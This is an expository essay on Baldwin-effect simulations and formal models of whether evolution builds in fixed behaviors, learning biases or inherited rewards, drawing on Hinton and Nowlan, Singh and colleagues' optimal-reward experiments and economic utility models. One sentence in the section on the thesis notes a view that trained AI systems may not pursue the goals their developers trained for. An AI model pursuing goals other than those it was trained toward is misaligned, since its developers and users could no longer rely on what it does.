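# What Baldwin-effect simulations suggest about whether evolution installs values or behaviors

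## What natural selection could build into a learning animal

The Baldwin effect is the influence that learning during individuals' lives has on which genes natural selection favors. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed it in 1896. Since 1987 researchers have studied it in computer simulations of simple artificial organisms that learn while they live, reproduce according to how well they do, and pass on altered or recombined copies of their genes. Unlike a field biologist, an experimenter can read every gene in such a population at any moment, and so can see what selection builds into the genome when organisms can learn. Selection might encode a finished behavior, or it might encode something that makes the behavior easy to learn from experience, such as a taste for the right food.

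### Fitness, learning and reward

Fitness is an organism's expected contribution of offspring, or of copies of its genes, to later generations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fitness*, most philosophers of biology treat it as a probabilistic disposition. A very fit animal may be killed by lightning before it breeds, just as a fragile glass may never break. Fitness also depends on how the number of offspring varies, not only on its average. A lineage that doubles every generation grows fourfold in two generations, while one that alternates between one offspring per parent and three grows only threefold, although both average two. Fitness is simpler in a simulation because the programmer defines it, for example as the number of food items an artificial animal eats before it dies.

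Lifetime learning is any change in behavior that comes from an individual's own experience and does not change its genes. In *Learning and Evolution*, a review of experiments with evolved neural networks and robots, Nolfi and Floreano (1999) point out that selection uses one number for each life, the number of offspring, whereas learning can use the information an individual's senses supply at every moment. But sensory information does not come with a measure of reproductive success. An animal cannot tell from the taste of a berry how eating it will affect the number of offspring it has. Nolfi and Floreano suggest that evolution can supply the missing evaluation through inherited circuitry that turns what the animal senses into its own training signal.

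Reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science, studies how an agent can learn from a signal of this kind. The agent senses its situation, acts, and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the mapping from what it senses to what it does, and the learning procedure adjusts the policy to raise the total reward the agent can expect over time. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues call the source of the reward a "critic" and stress that an animal's critic is inside its body. On this account, the reward is the signal that the nervous system produces when sugar touches the tongue, not the sugar itself. Early simulation papers call the component that computes the reward an evaluation network. An engineer writes the reward function for a learning program, but theorists trace an animal's reward function to evolution, as *Illuminating the Three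 Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) notes.

### Baldwin's proposal

In *A New Factor in Evolution* (1896), Baldwin argued that learning could set the direction of evolution even if offspring do not inherit what their parents acquired in life. Biologists were still arguing over whether such inheritance, an idea associated with Lamarck, occurs. Animals that can learn to overcome a difficulty survive, so their inborn tendencies stay in the population, including half-formed ones that would be useless on their own. This gives the species time to accumulate the variations that a complete instinct requires. Baldwin's example is gripping with the thumb against the fingers. Suppose some ancestors discovered this grip under pressure, and it was so useful that all the young who failed to learn it died. Each generation would learn it afresh, and an inborn version could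 evolve whenever the right variations happened to appear.

Baldwin also thought that pleasure and pain steer learning. In his account, pleasure makes an animal produce an excess of varied movements, and it keeps those that bring the pleasant stimulation back, while pain reduces movement. The original paper therefore included something close to an inherited reward, although Baldwin insisted that his evolutionary argument did not depend on it.

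The Baldwin effect can look Lamarckian, and people still confuse the two. Turney, in *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect*, explains the difference using an animal that stretches its neck to reach high leaves. In Lamarck's account, its young are born with slightly longer necks because the parent stretched. In Baldwin's, they inherit only the ability to stretch. Good stretchers survive, and any descendants that happen to be born with longer necks do better still. Lamarck's account would also need a mechanism for working backward from an altered body or brain to the genes that would have produced it. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, the paper that brought the effect into computer simulation, argue that the route from genes through development and learning to behavior is too complicated to run in reverse. Learning does not alter the genome but changes which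 genomes survive, which is also how *Personality Requires Struggle* (2026), a study of evolved chess-playing agents, defines the effect.

Turney's main complaint is that simulation researchers had considered only the benefits of learning and not its drawbacks. Learning helps evolution because an animal whose genes specify a behavior almost correctly can learn the rest. Selection can then favor it over an animal whose genes are nowhere close, whereas without learning both would fail equally. But learning takes time and energy, it exposes the young to danger while they are still incompetent, and an unlucky individual may never have the experience it needs. In a stable environment, an animal born with the behavior will tend to outcompete one that has to learn it.

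In genetic assimilation, an inborn trait replaces a learned one over generations. The biologist Conrad Waddington, who coined the term, used it more broadly to cover any trait that first appears in response to an environmental stimulus and later appears without it. He exposed fruit fly embryos to ether, bred from those that developed a doubled thorax, and after about twenty generations had flies that grew one without ether.

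Researchers use the term "Baldwin effect" inconsistently, which causes confusion. Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, reserve it for cases in which a learned behavior becomes genetically fixed, while Turney applies it to all the ways learning influences evolution. Turney's broader usage is better because learning does not always have to give way to instinct, and "genetic assimilation" can name the cases in which it does. Baldwin himself thought that learning gives instincts time to accumulate in most animals, but that in humans the inborn instincts had broken up and left room for what children learn from other people.

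### Four things a genome might install

The genes of an animal that lives on ripe red fruit could lead it to the fruit in at least four ways. These would produce different behavior when the environment changes.

The simplest thing natural selection could build in is an inherited behavior, a response to a situation that the genome specifies and that needs no learning. For example, a newborn animal might competently approach and bite anything red and round from its first day. If trees with yellow fruit replace those with red fruit, the animal keeps biting red things and starves.

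Or the genes could supply a learning bias, an inherited readiness to learn some things faster than others. This animal has no preferences about what to approach at birth, but it learns to connect color with food after two meals, when it would have needed fifty to connect birdsong with food. The bias can also lie in where a young animal goes and what it looks at, which affect what it has the chance to learn. Nolfi and Floreano report both sorts of bias in evolved robots, and describe what the robots inherit as a predisposition to learn to behave well, rather than to behave well. An animal that readily connects color with food would have little trouble learning to find yellow fruit, but a lot of trouble with fruit it could find only by ear. As Turney observes, a strong bias speeds learning when it points the right way and is hard to correct when it does not.

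An animal with an inherited reward for sweetness gets a positive signal when it tastes something sweet, and it comes to repeat whatever led to that taste. Its genes specify nothing about redness or trees. It will also learn to find yellow fruit, honey, and even water sweetened with saccharin, although saccharin does not feed it. Its nervous system rewards sweetness as a proxy for fitness because the two went together in past environments.

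A represented goal is an outcome that an agent has a concept of and plans toward. An animal with nourishment as a represented goal could work out a route to an orchard it had only seen from a hilltop, with no reward along the way to train it. It would also lose interest in saccharin once it found out that saccharin does not nourish. Turney denies that any organism could have fitness itself as a goal, because no organism can tell whether a given action will contribute to its fitness. Animals instead have simpler goals, such as finding "sweet, fatty food", which serve them well or badly depending on the environment. This is surely right about a monkey choosing between branches, but a human who has read some biology can at least form the goal of fitness, however poorly she would pursue it.

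Real animals can inherit both values and behaviors. A sweetness reward is useless to a newborn that never puts anything in its mouth, so some inherited behavior has to get the learning started. One of the robots that Nolfi and Floreano describe always began life by backing up until it met an object and then turning, and its learning started from there. Whether evolution mainly installed values or behaviors therefore depends on how much of the adult's competence the instinct accounts for, not just on whether an instinct is present.

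### Two meanings of "values"

People who ask whether evolution gave us our values may mean either inherited rewards or learned values. Inherited rewards are the signals that score an animal's situation and steer its learning. Learned values are what an individual comes to pursue after learning.

Two sisters of the fruit-eating species could inherit the same sweetness reward and still learn to value different things. If one grows up beside an orchard and the other near wild beehives, then as adults the first will head for the orchard gate whenever she sees it, and the second will follow bees. Singh and colleagues draw a similar distinction between primary and secondary rewards. Evolution hard-wires primary rewards. Secondary rewards are learned predictions of primary ones that have become rewarding in their own right, as the sight of the gate has for the first sister. Psychologists can often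 tell the two apart because a secondary reward loses its appeal unless experience keeps pairing it with the primary reward it predicts. The chance to explore stays rewarding without such pairing, and children explore very soon after birth, so Singh and colleagues count curiosity as a primary reward, even though it doesn't serve a bodily need like hunger.

This ambiguity can invalidate an argument. Showing that a genome specifies a reward for sweetness does not show which learned values will develop from it. Likewise, a population in which every adult seeks out orchards may have no gene specific to orchards, since its members may simply all like sweet food and live in the same area.

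### The thesis and its tests

One popular view of evolution combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The learning claim is that selection mostly builds learning mechanisms and comparatively little ready-made behavior. The reward claim is that inherited rewards steer those mechanisms.

This account of evolution matters in debates about artificial intelligence because developers also shape their systems by a process that favors some results over others. Natural selection shaped humans for reproductive success, yet many use contraception. Some writers take this as a warning that trained AI systems will not pursue the goals their developers trained them for, while others find the human case encouraging.

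Testing the learning claim requires a definition of "mostly". One workable measure is the share of an adult's competence that disappears when an experimenter blocks learning from birth. The claim gains support if a population that could evolve either fixed behavior or learning still produces incompetent newborns that grow into competent adults, even after many generations in a steady world. It loses support if newborns come to perform as well as adults, so that blocking learning does not reduce adult competence. The world needs to be steady because fixed behavior is very unlikely to succeed in one that changes within a single lifetime, and learning's success there would apply only to similar worlds.

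The number of generations matters just as much. Fontanari and Santos object that the early simulations, and many replications, showed only that selection favors the ability to learn, which they do not find surprising. A run that stops early will not show whether an inborn version of the behavior then replaces the learned one. Even if learning ability rises during the first few dozen generations, selection may stop favoring it later.

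The reward claim can be tested by replacing the evolved reward with a random one, leaving everything else unchanged, and letting the animals learn. If they now learn useless things, the evolved reward was steering their learning. The evidence is stronger if, in an unfamiliar environment, animals with the intact reward learn new behavior that suits it. It would count against the claim if animals learned just as well with the random reward, if a population started with an influential reward but came to rely on inherited behavior over the generations, or if animals learned with no score for outcomes at all. Nolfi and Floreano describe robots that learn to steer around obstacles without any such score. The robots' genes set how each connection in a small neural network changes with activity.

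Hinton and Nowlan concede in a footnote that their organisms must be able to recognize success before the Baldwin effect can occur. They built this ability in by assumption, so their simulation cannot show that selection would have produced it, and the footnote does not support the reward claim.

In general, what a simulation can show about evolution depends on what the experimenter leaves free to evolve, and this differs a good deal between designs. In all of them, the experimenter also sets the rule for fitness.

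| Kind of simulation | What the experimenter fixes | What is free to evolve | Could the whole behavior become inborn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed learning signal | What counts as success in learning, and the learning procedure | Which parts of the behavior are inborn, or where learning starts | Yes |
| Evolving learning rules | The layout of the network; its connections start at random strengths | How each connection changes with experience | Only simple routines |
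| Behavior and reward both inherited | The learning procedure | The starting behavior and the circuitry that evaluates situations | Yes |
| Reward only | The learning procedure and an untrained starting policy | The reward function | No |

The entries in the right-hand column limit what each result can mean. *Habitats* (2026), a reward-only design, evolves rewards in the form of short computer programs and trains a fresh policy on each new one. This design can show which rewards selection favors, but not whether selection favors rewards over instincts, because its genomes cannot encode instincts. Designs with a fixed learning signal can test learning against inborn behavior, but they cannot show where the signal comes from. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026), whose experiments assign one layer of a network to evolution and another to lifetime learning, explicitly cautions that prescribing this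 division of labor does not demonstrate a Baldwin effect. Inborn behavior and reward compete for the same role only when both can evolve.

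## Formal models of when selection favors a reward over a fixed act

We can work out part of the competition between inherited behavior and inherited reward without a simulation. In a toy example with invented numbers, an animal lives among several feeding sites, only one of which has food during its lifetime. With probability *p*, that is the site where its ancestors ate. An animal whose genes send it straight to the ancestral site gets all the food in a fraction *p* of lifetimes and none in the others, so it averages *p*. A second animal has no inborn destination but finds eating rewarding, so it searches until it finds food and then keeps returning to that site. It loses a tenth of the food by searching, so it gets 0.9 wherever the food is. Selection favors the reward when *p* is below 0.9 and the fixed act when *p* is above 0.9.

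That threshold falls as the losses from learning grow. If predators patrol the ground between the sites, and the searching animal ends up with only 0.6, the fixed act does better whenever the food is at the ancestral site more than 60 percent of the time. Learning also works better if the food stays in one place, because an animal whose food moved every day would face the losses of a new search every day. Selection therefore favors the reward most when conditions differ between lifetimes but stay stable within them.

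Comparing averages in this way works only if each animal's luck is independent of the others'. If the food instead moves for the whole population at once, every animal that relies on the fixed act starves the first time, even if such moves happen only once in a hundred generations. More generally, Robson and Robalino (2025) explain in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* that in the long run, a type whose members take risks independently outgrows a type whose members face the same odds but succeed or fail together. Changes that hit everyone at once therefore favor the reward more than the averages suggest.

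An animal could also inherit both the destination and the reward, go to the ancestral site first, and search only if it finds nothing there. With *p* at 0.8, the fixed act earns 0.8, the reward alone earns 0.9, and the combination earns 0.98. The fixed act can beat the combination only if the capacity to learn lowers fitness even when the animal does not use it. In humans it does. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, mention the energy that human brains consume and the danger that infants' large heads pose to mothers in childbirth.

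### Old information and new information

Economists have developed a more general version of this argument to explain why people have preferences at all. They use utility functions, which rank outcomes by how much an individual wants them. A utility function plays much the same role as an inherited reward, except that it guides choices among outcomes the individual foresees, while a reward trains behavior after an outcome occurs.

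Robson and Robalino model a forager that divides its time among several foods, each of which it can look for in several places. If the odds of finding each food in each place have been the same for long enough, selection can fix everything, including where to look and for how long. If the odds are local and recent, selection has had no chance to act on them, but the forager can observe them. It then does best if it inherits tastes that weight the foods by their contribution to fitness and is free to satisfy those tastes as local conditions allow. Economists in this field often write that "Nature knows" the long-standing facts, meaning that these regularities lasted long enough to affect which genes survived.

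In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) ask why evolution made us want food for its own sake. Selection depends on offspring, so we could have wanted only offspring and treated food as a means to them. They answer that the relevant information is split between evolution and the individual. Countless generations have established that food is good for survival, and an individual would gain nothing by checking, but only the individual can see where the food is today. Selection can pass on the old information by making food attractive in itself, and the individual uses the new information to decide how to get it. One of their examples is mate choice. People aren't born knowing that the compatibility of two parents' immune systems affects their children, and they can't inspect a partner's immune system, but partners with compatible ones appear to smell good.

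In their formal model, an individual chooses an action *x*, which could be how much to eat. The best amount depends on conditions that nobody observes directly. There are two clues to it. The ancestral clue *s* has shaped the individual's inherited utility, and the individual observes the local clue *t*. In the simplest case, fitness falls with the square of the distance between *x* and the best amount, and the ideal choice is a weighted average of the clues, λ*s* + (1 − λ)*t*. The weight λ is the precision of the ancestral clue as a share of the precision of both. An individual that sees only *t* will still make the ideal choice if it maximizes

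$$\text{expected offspring} \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,(x-s)^2$$

The second term is an inherited taste for doing what suited the ancestors. If ancestral conditions point to eating 10 units, local evidence points to 6, and the two clues are equally precise, the taste has a weight of 1 and the individual eats 8. If λ is 0.8 instead, the weight is 4 and it eats 9.2. If the ancestral clue is worthless, the weight is zero, and an individual that cares only about offspring does as well as possible. Caring only about offspring would also be enough if the individual knew everything the ancestral clue contains.

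In the model in Rayo and Robson's revised *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (2013), the strength of a preference depends on how ignorant the individual is of an outcome's significance, rather than, as one would expect, on how much the outcome contributes to fitness. Their earlier draft gives the example of a hike across Baffin Island. Hikers worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although rivers are the greater danger overall because there are so many to cross. There is rarely a good reason to approach a large animal with fangs, whatever the local circumstances, but hikers often have good reasons to cross a river and have to judge each crossing on the spot.

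Samuelson and Swinkels start from a different limitation. Their individual has evidence about both options but must interpret all of it by the same rule, even if some of it is much less reliable. In one of their examples, restated here in terms of a meal, an animal can see exactly how likely it is to survive if it eats, and this chance varies evenly between 0 and 1. Its impression of its chances without the meal is pure noise spread over the same range, but the true chance is always 1/3. When the two options look equally good, its chance of surviving averages 1/2 if it eats and 1/3 if it doesn't, so eating is better by 1/6. An animal that cares only about surviving to reproduce will therefore turn down too many meals. A liking for eating corrects the mistake, and it works best when it is a third as strong as the value placed on surviving to reproduce.

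A utility for reproductive success alone suffices if the individual interprets its evidence correctly when it is undecided. Misjudgments elsewhere do no harm because they don't change its choices. Samuelson and Swinkels show that an individual with only one rule for all kinds of evidence will almost never meet this condition exactly. A liking for an act therefore makes up for the individual's errors about that act. An act can be vital to fitness without needing a utility of its own, as courtship is if an animal likes sex and understands that courtship leads to it.

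Selection could in principle produce better beliefs instead of tastes, but Samuelson and Swinkels think this is far harder. Mutations can easily make some individuals like carrots a little more than others, and selection can then favor those with the best diets. Inborn knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body would take vastly more trial and error. Even our rudimentary knowledge of nutrition would fill thousands of pages, compared with a couple of dozen for a description of basic grammar, which people seem to know partly from birth.

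At one extreme, the tastes in both models amount to fixed acts. When the ancestral clue is far more precise than the local one, Rayo and Robson's individual ignores what it sees. When an individual's evidence is nearly uninformative, the liking in Samuelson and Swinkels's model can become so strong that hardly any evidence overrides it. Samuelson and Swinkels give blinking as an example, since we can put it off for only a few seconds and are unlikely to have reliable evidence that we should. This agrees with the toy example, in which a high *p* favors the fixed act.

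However, both models assume that the individual already represents something close to offspring as a goal, and that selection only adds tastes to that goal. Few if any animals represent such a goal.

An animal that cannot predict how many offspring a choice will produce might learn from the offspring it has, but it has too few. Robson and Robalino compare two options. The better one yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and the worse one has these odds reversed. An animal that tries each option once, commits to whichever did better, and picks at random after a tie will choose the worse option a third of the time. It then averages about 1.56 offspring, against 1.67 for an animal with an inherited preference for the better option. If both lineages start at the same size, the one with the preference is about four times as large after twenty generations. Food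 is a more useful signal because an animal eats thousands of times in its life.

### The best reward for a given learner

The economists' individuals calculate, but most animals have to learn by trial and error, and which reward suits them depends on how they learn. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, give a definition of the best reward that takes this into account. In the slightly fuller notation that Singh and colleagues used a year later, with Sorg as a fourth author, it is

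$$r^{*}=\arg\max_{r\in R}\;\mathbb{E}_{e\sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\langle A(r),\,e\rangle}\,[F(h)]$$

Here *A* is an agent with a particular way of learning, and *R* is the set of reward functions it could have. *P* is a probability distribution over the environments the agent might be born into, and *e* is one of those environments. *A*(*r*) is the agent equipped with reward *r*, and *h* is the history of everything it senses and does over its life in *e*. *F*(*h*) is the fitness of that life. 𝔼 is the average over environments and over the chance events within a life. The best reward, *r*\*, is the one that gives the agent the highest average fitness.

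The set *R* always includes a reward given whenever fitness increases, so by definition the best reward in *R* can't do worse than that one. Experiments are needed only to find out how much better the best reward does and what it rewards.

In the first experiment, Singh and colleagues put an agent on a grid of 36 squares divided by barriers, with food in one corner and water in another. These corners stayed the same throughout a life of 75,000 steps but varied between lives. The agent gained a point of fitness for each step on which it was not hungry, and none for drinking. But it could not eat while thirsty, and after a drink it had a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst.

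The best reward gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty. It therefore penalized thirst by 0.04, although water added nothing to fitness directly. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based reward had some penalty for thirst, but when the penalty was too large, the agents drank so often that they did not eat enough. The reward reflected the fact that drinking makes eating possible, which was true in every environment, and each agent learned the way between food and water in its own environment. The economists describe the same division between old and new information.

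Another experiment gave the agent two boxes containing food that escaped unless the agent ate it on the step after opening the box. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent did in its youth could affect its fitness at the time. The best of 54,000 reward functions made a half-open box less unpleasant than other states in which the agent was hungry. Agents with this reward spent their youth opening boxes and were ready to eat as soon as food appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward began to learn that boxes contain food only when they were halfway through life. Singh and colleagues compare the early box-opening to play.

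The largest difference came in an experiment by Singh and colleagues with three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and whenever the agent ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of another. The agent could see a worm only when standing on the same square. Over lives of 10,000 steps, agents rewarded only for eating caught an average of 1.1 worms, while agents that moved at random caught 61. The best reward put a small weight on eating (0.147) and a large one on actions the agent had not recently taken in its current position (0.989). Agents with this reward caught 409.

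Agents rewarded for exactly what the researchers counted did worse than random agents. They planned with a model of the world learned from experience and built on the assumption that their current observations told them everything relevant. The model therefore could not represent that a worm never reappears where the agent has just eaten one. The agents kept expecting food where they had found it before, and they got stuck. A reward for novelty kept agents moving, even though their model was just as wrong.

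Rewarding fitness directly fails in these experiments because the learners have short lives or poor models. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a simple fitness-based reward would suffice for a learner with enough time, a stable environment, an adequate representation of it and a learning procedure guaranteed to find the best policy. In *The Optimal Reward Problem*, Sorg (2011) tested this by letting agents see the worm and varying how many steps ahead they could plan. Eight steps were enough to reach a worm from anywhere, and a reward for novelty helped only the agents that planned fewer steps than that.

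The experiments show which of the available rewards is best, but not whether mutation and selection would have found it. The researchers chose the ingredients of the rewards, and in the corridor experiment they included novelty because they expected it to help. They also searched through the possible rewards directly instead of letting a population evolve.

### Short lives and changing rivals

In the toy example, the more fitness an agent loses by learning, the more selection favors the fixed act. Another experiment by Sorg shows that the loss from learning can also change which reward is best. Sorg writes about engineers designing agents, but the mathematics is the same, with the engineer's goals in place of fitness. The agent could eat worms for 0.04 points each, or carry a worm to a pond, use it as bait, and eat a fish for 1 point. Finding worms was easy, but fishing took about 12,000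 steps to learn, partly because the agent had to avoid eating the bait on the way.

The best reward led agents to live on worms in lives of up to 25,000 steps and to fish in lives of 26,000 steps or more. In lives of between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, agents had time to learn to fish but not to benefit from it. The best reward for these lives made eating fish very unpleasant and eating worms very pleasant, the reverse of how the two foods ranked in the score Sorg used to judge the agents. When Sorg made the agents act at random more often, they had more trouble getting the bait to the pond, and they had to live longer before fishing became the better strategy. The best reward for a short-lived or clumsy learner can therefore discourage what would be most valuable to a better learner.

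The formula treats the distribution of environments as given, but for most animals the environment includes other animals that are also learning and evolving. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) adapts the formula to this case. If only one agent learns, the others are a stable part of its environment and there is a single best reward, but if all of them learn, each one's behavior affects the fitness of the rest, and the reward that best matches fitness keeps changing. For example, a strong reward for storing food might help a species until its neighbors become good at stealing.

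Abrantes and colleagues conclude that there is "no clear fixed point" toward which the reward would evolve. They avoid the problem in their own simulations by giving agents a fixed reward based on the survival of their genes. They say this is possible only because a programmer can supply the reward from outside. Their conclusion about fixed points is a little too strong in general, since competing species can settle into a stable balance in which no change of reward would benefit any of them. But a lineage that has not reached such a balance will tend to have rewards suited to its rivals' earlier behavior. Researchers can watch this happen in simulated ecosystems with evolving rewards.

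### What the models take for granted

Like the reward-only simulations, the optimal-reward formula assumes an agent that learns from rewards, so it cannot be used to compare rewards with instincts or other ways of learning. Samuelson and Swinkels's model has the same limitation, because every individual in it maximizes utility from the start. They mention in a footnote that if the odds never changed, the problem would be trivial, because evolution could reward the right action.

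As that remark suggests, a sufficiently flexible reward in these models can imitate an instinct. Sorg constructs such a reward by assigning 0 to the action that a fixed policy prescribes in each situation and −1 to every other action. The fixed policy is then the best behavior under this reward in any environment. So finding that a reward is optimal favors values over behaviors only if the reward attaches to outcomes, such as the taste of sugar, and leaves open how the animal achieves them. The rewards for hunger and thirst meet this standard. The reward for half-open boxes comes closer to specifying an act, though the agent still had to learn where the boxes were and how to get to them.

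Rayo and Robson consider an alternative to inherited tastes, an "automaton" whose genes specify the best act for every possible local clue. In their model it does exactly as well as an individual with the right tastes. They reject it as unrealistic, arguing that an animal able to draw inferences is probably more efficient than one with an immense list of instructions. But they call this argument speculative and allow that our having tastes may be a historical accident. The argument is plausible when an animal faces many possible situations but weak when it faces only a few. The model leaves out the resources needed to store instructions or to learn, so it can't show how many situations there must be before tastes are more efficient.

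Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, has a stronger result for individuals who repeatedly choose among gambles with unknown odds. A utility function based on expected offspring, combined with a simple rule of thumb, lets them adapt quickly to any odds. Conversely, any rule that is optimal for all possible odds must implicitly contain the same utility function. An individual following such a rule chooses as if it had the utility function, but its nervous system need not contain a signal that scores outcomes. A rule can also work well for the odds an animal actually meets without being optimal for all possible odds.

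Vromen's *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis* objects that Robson's accounts of how utility functions evolved neglect other ideas in evolutionary theory, and that human behavior looks somewhat different when those ideas are taken seriously. The critique discusses specialized mental modules and "fast and frugal" rules of thumb, among other themes. For instance, a young animal that eats whatever its mother eats will adjust to local conditions without having to evaluate any outcome.

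The toy example compares a reward with a fixed act, but it assumes that learning earns 0.9. In an evolving population, that figure would depend on how good the learning mechanism had become. A reward attached to a poor learner could earn less than a crude instinct, and selection might remove the reward before the learning improved.

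## Simulations in which the experimenter fixes the learning signal

Simulations in which the experimenter supplies the signal for success can show how much of a behavior becomes inborn and how much each generation still has to learn, but they cannot show a reward evolving.

### Twenty genes and a thousand guesses

The simulation by Hinton and Nowlan is the simplest of these, and many later ones build on it. Each organism has 20 genes, and each gene controls one possible connection in a small neural network. A gene can take one of three forms, or alleles. The first makes the connection, the second leaves it out, and the third installs a switch that the organism can open or close during its life. Only one of the roughly one million possible networks is useful. If this is the network with all 20 connections, as later accounts usually assume, the first allele is correct, the second is wrong and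 the third is learnable.

The organism learns by guessing. It sets all its switches at random, up to 1,000 times, and stops when it happens on the useful network. Nothing tells it whether a guess was close. A single wrong allele makes success impossible, because there is no switch at that position to correct it. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, give the fitness of an organism that succeeds after *g* guesses as

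$$F = 1 + \frac{19\,(1000-g)}{1000}$$

An organism that never succeeds has a fitness of 1, and one born with all 20 correct alleles has a fitness of 20. Fitter organisms mate more often. A child takes its genes up to a random point from one parent and the rest from the other. It inherits none of the switch settings its parents discovered.

In the first generation, half the alleles were learnable, a quarter were correct and a quarter were wrong. Only about three in 1,000 organisms would have no wrong alleles, and these would typically have about 13 learnable genes each. The formula gives the following figures for organisms without wrong alleles.

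| Learnable genes | Chance of success in a lifetime | Average fitness | Gain in fitness from one more correct gene at birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 11% | 2.1 | 49% |
| 10 | 62% | 7.9 | 48% |
| 9 | 86% | 11.6 | 31% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 19.4 | 1.6% |
| 1 | over 99.9% | 19.96 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 100% | 20 | none |

The upper rows show how strongly selection favors each additional correct allele when organisms can learn. Selection can accumulate these alleles one at a time, whereas without learning it would have nothing to act on until an organism with every correct allele appeared by chance.

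This advantage almost disappears in the lower rows, where learning is fast. An organism with five learnable genes needs, on average, only 32 of its 1,000 guesses. Making all five genes correct at birth would save those guesses but raise its fitness by only about 3 percent.

Weak selection on the last few connections can't fully explain why so many learnable alleles remained in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation. Hinton and Nowlan remark on this weakness, and Santos and colleagues, who also found many learnable alleles left when they repeated the simulation, give it as the explanation. But *How to Shift Bias*, a later analysis of the model, reports that average fitness after 50 generations was about 11.6. The formula gives that value for nine learnable genes, and at nine, one more correct allele would still raise fitness by 31 percent, which is very strong selection. The lack of mutation probably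 mattered more. Later generations descended mostly from a few early organisms, and if all of those had the learnable allele at some position, no mating could produce the correct one there. So the run supports the general point about fast learning, but the amount of learning left at the end is little evidence of what selection would have done with a steady supply of mutations.

The model also shows a problem with measuring how much of a skill is inborn by blocking learning from birth. In an organism with nine learnable genes, 11 of the 20 connections are inborn. If an experimenter set the other nine at random and froze them, the organism would have the useful network only once in 512 times. When a skill is all or nothing, blocking learning can eliminate it even if learning supplied less than half of the connections.

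*Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, an early follow-up, notes that Hinton and Nowlan used random search rather than true learning. They knew this and argued that a more sophisticated learner would only strengthen their case. Such a learner would certainly help evolution find the useful network. But if it needed fewer guesses, it would also weaken selection for inborn connections sooner, so more of the behavior could stay learned.

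### Whether learning was necessary

Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution without learning never solved the problem. They argued that even if a perfect organism appeared, mating with an ordinary one would nearly always break up its set of genes, so it would have fewer than one perfect child on average.

Santos and colleagues show that this is a mistake. If the first parent is perfect and supplies all but the child's last gene, the other parent has to supply only one correct allele. It does so half the time when correct and wrong alleles are equally common. Averaged over the 19 places where the child's genes can switch from one parent to the other, about one child in 19 is perfect. A perfect organism has a fitness of 20, so it gets about 20 matings and has slightly more than one perfect child on average. In 100 runs without learning, the perfect genotype took over the population 14 times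 within 150 generations.

Learning was therefore not necessary, although 14 percent is a poor success rate compared with a population that learned the solution well before generation 50. Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr have since proved in *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect* (2026) that learning can make evolution much faster. They analyzed a very simple evolutionary algorithm on a benchmark with an adjustable constant. Raising the constant slows evolution sharply when individuals don't learn, but not when they learn and pass on only their original genes.

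How much learning speeds up evolution therefore depends on the problem. Hinton and Nowlan concede that the effect matters only where evolution would struggle to find a path without learning. This dispute about speed matters less to the question of whether evolution installs values or behaviors than what the genome contains at the end of a simulation.

### Which parts become inborn

In Hinton and Nowlan's model, all 20 connections are equally important and equally hard to learn. Morgan, Suchow and Griffiths (2020), in *What the Baldwin Effect affects depends on the nature of plasticity*, varied both importance and difficulty. Their organisms can acquire ten traits, which could represent the steps in a bird's dust bath. For each trait, an organism has either a fixed allele, which guarantees the trait, or a learnable allele, which produces it with some probability, usually one half. A fixed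 allele is always at least as good as a learnable one, so selection favors it for every trait. But most mutations produce learnable alleles, so selection has to be strong enough to outweigh these mutations.

Fixed alleles became most common for traits that were hard to learn or contributed most to fitness. They also became common for traits that other traits depended on. For example, the Yandruwandha people of Australia soak nardoo seeds, which are otherwise toxic, and the rest of the preparation would be useless without this step. If each trait depends on the ones before it, selection fixes the early traits more than the late ones. Morgan and colleagues also cite Fontanari and Santos's finding that fixed alleles are less likely to take over completely if individuals have more opportunities to learn.

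Morgan and colleagues then replaced the assumed probabilities with 2,400 human learners, in 40 generations of 60. Each participant saw eight cartoon amoebas correctly sorted into good and bad for 15 seconds, then had to sort them from memory. Each participant also had a simulated genome of eight genes, one per amoeba. A fixed allele earned full credit for its amoeba whatever the participant answered. The participants who did best supplied the genes for the next generation.

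When a single feature such as color determined which amoebas were good, people sorted 99 percent of them correctly, and fixed alleles became no more common than mutation alone would make them. Fixed alleles spread most when the rule had an exception, which lowered accuracy to 85 percent, and especially at the genes for the exceptional amoebas. The genes and selection were artificial, but the differences in difficulty came from human learners and had the predicted effect.

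Learning from others can reverse assimilation. In another version of the model, a trait becomes easier to learn as more of the previous generation has it. If learning is unreliable until most of the population has the trait, fixed alleles first spread and then decline. The genes make the trait common, which makes it easy to learn from others, and selection then stops maintaining the genes. The fixed allele settles at about 10 percent, the level that mutation alone produces, when everyone can reliably learn a common trait, compared with about 90 percent when nobody can learn it.

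### From connections to tendencies

Both models give every learnable item its own gene. Real nervous systems don't work this way, which is the main objection in *Computational Explorations of the Baldwin Effect* (Downing, 2009) to applying the models to brains. A human brain has around 10¹⁴ connections between neurons, but humans have only tens of thousands of genes. Genes also affect the brain through a long process of development, in which one gene influences many connections and no gene corresponds to a particular behavior. A mutation therefore has almost no chance of reproducing the exact changes that learning made.

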